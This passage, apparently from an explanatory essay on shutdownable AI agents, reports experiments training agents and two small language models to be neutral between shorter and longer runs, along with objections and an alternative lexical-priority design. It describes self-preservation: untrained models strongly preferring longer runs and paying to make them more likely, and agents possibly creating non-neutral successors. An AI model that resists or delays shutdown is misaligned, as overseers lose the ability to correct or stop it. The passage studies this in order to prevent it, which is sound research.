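Cullen and colleagues trained agents on many grids in which pressing a button delayed shutdown. In new grids, these agents chose fairly randomly between shorter and longer runs. They collected 11% to 18% more of the value available for the run length they chose than conventionally trained agents did, perhaps because choosing randomly made them less dependent on the details of the training grids.

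A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 99.5% and Llama with 78.9%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost always chose the better option of each length. Choosing randomly between runs of different value suggests that the models leave those runs unranked rather than rank them equally.

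The researchers then gave the models a kind of problem that was not in their training, in which they could pay to make a longer run more likely. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, the share of questions where paying was the most likely answer fell from more than half to less than 1%. These effects are substantial, but Thornley's condition requires the probability to be zero. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a more capable agent would do if it could actually interfere with its shutdown.

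Llama also learned not to influence shutdown in cases where influencing it would have left its score for every run length unchanged or even improved it. Thornley's condition doesn't require this. Qwen instead favoured influencing shutdown when that improved those scores, and became almost indifferent when it left them unchanged.

These agents are deliberately inconsistent, since they choose differently from the same options on different occasions. They also must not treat their first choice as a precedent, because a habit of always choosing the longer run would have the same effect as preferring it.

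### Objections and an alternative

Thorstad objects that an agent can often do more good in a longer run. If a short run is worth 2 and a long run 4, an agent that chooses randomly gets 3 on average. If the long run is worth 400, it gets 201, and the loss grows without limit as the long run improves. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, since it compares the agent only with what it could have achieved in a run of the same length. They chose the measure because an agent that reliably picked the longer run would have the kind of preference that may lead it to resist shutdown. People could avoid much of the loss by deciding how long an agent should run, rather than letting it choose.

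Thorstad also suggests that an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down when asked, much as a dog may want to eat something but drop it on command. An agent in an assistance game reasons this way because a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be bad. The approach therefore works only if the agent is uncertain enough and trusts the person enough. Thornley's agents can remain neutral about shutdown without learning what people value.

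Agents could also create other agents that lack their neutrality. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that missing preferences alone don't prevent this. But exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent has no reason to give anything up to hide what it is doing if hiding it would only delay shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. Their agent first compares options by whether they comply with the person's instruction to shut down or keep running, and considers its task only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh compliance. A large bonus for compliance would not guarantee this. If the bonus were 100 and each task were worth 10, an agent with 11 tasks left would gain more by ignoring an instruction to shut down.

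This gives the agent a complete ranking, so it doesn't depend on missing comparisons. But an absolute priority can override everything else when results are uncertain. An agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any trip has some chance of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for example by keeping a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But the agent would still neglect its task whenever doing so even slightly improved its chance of complying. How to build such an agent is also an open problem.

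### Comparing the designs

A designer can combine several ways of handling an unknown objective. An agent could weigh the utility functions it considers possible to decide whether a question is worth asking, keep a set of them to represent a person who is torn, and fix a ranking for small choices it must make quickly. The table compares these designs, using the action worth 10 or −8 as an example.

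| Design | What it preserves | What it risks | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a ranking | A consistent record, which is also faithful if the ranking keeps every known comparison | Repeating a wrong guess, and never asking because it treats the guess as knowledge | Always acts or always switches off |
| Weigh possible utility functions | How likely and how strong each preference is, and a consistent record while the probabilities and scale stay fixed | Depending on an arbitrary scale, and mistaking a torn person for one who makes errors | Acts, for an average of 2.8, if it can't ask |
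| Keep a set of utility functions | The difference between a tie and a missing comparison | Having no answer, or picking in ways that no ranking fits | May act or switch off, if it can't ask |
| Ask | The person's control, and the chance to learn the true ranking | Delay, cost and the person's errors, and no answer if the person is torn | Defers, for 6 − 9.2e minus the cost of asking |
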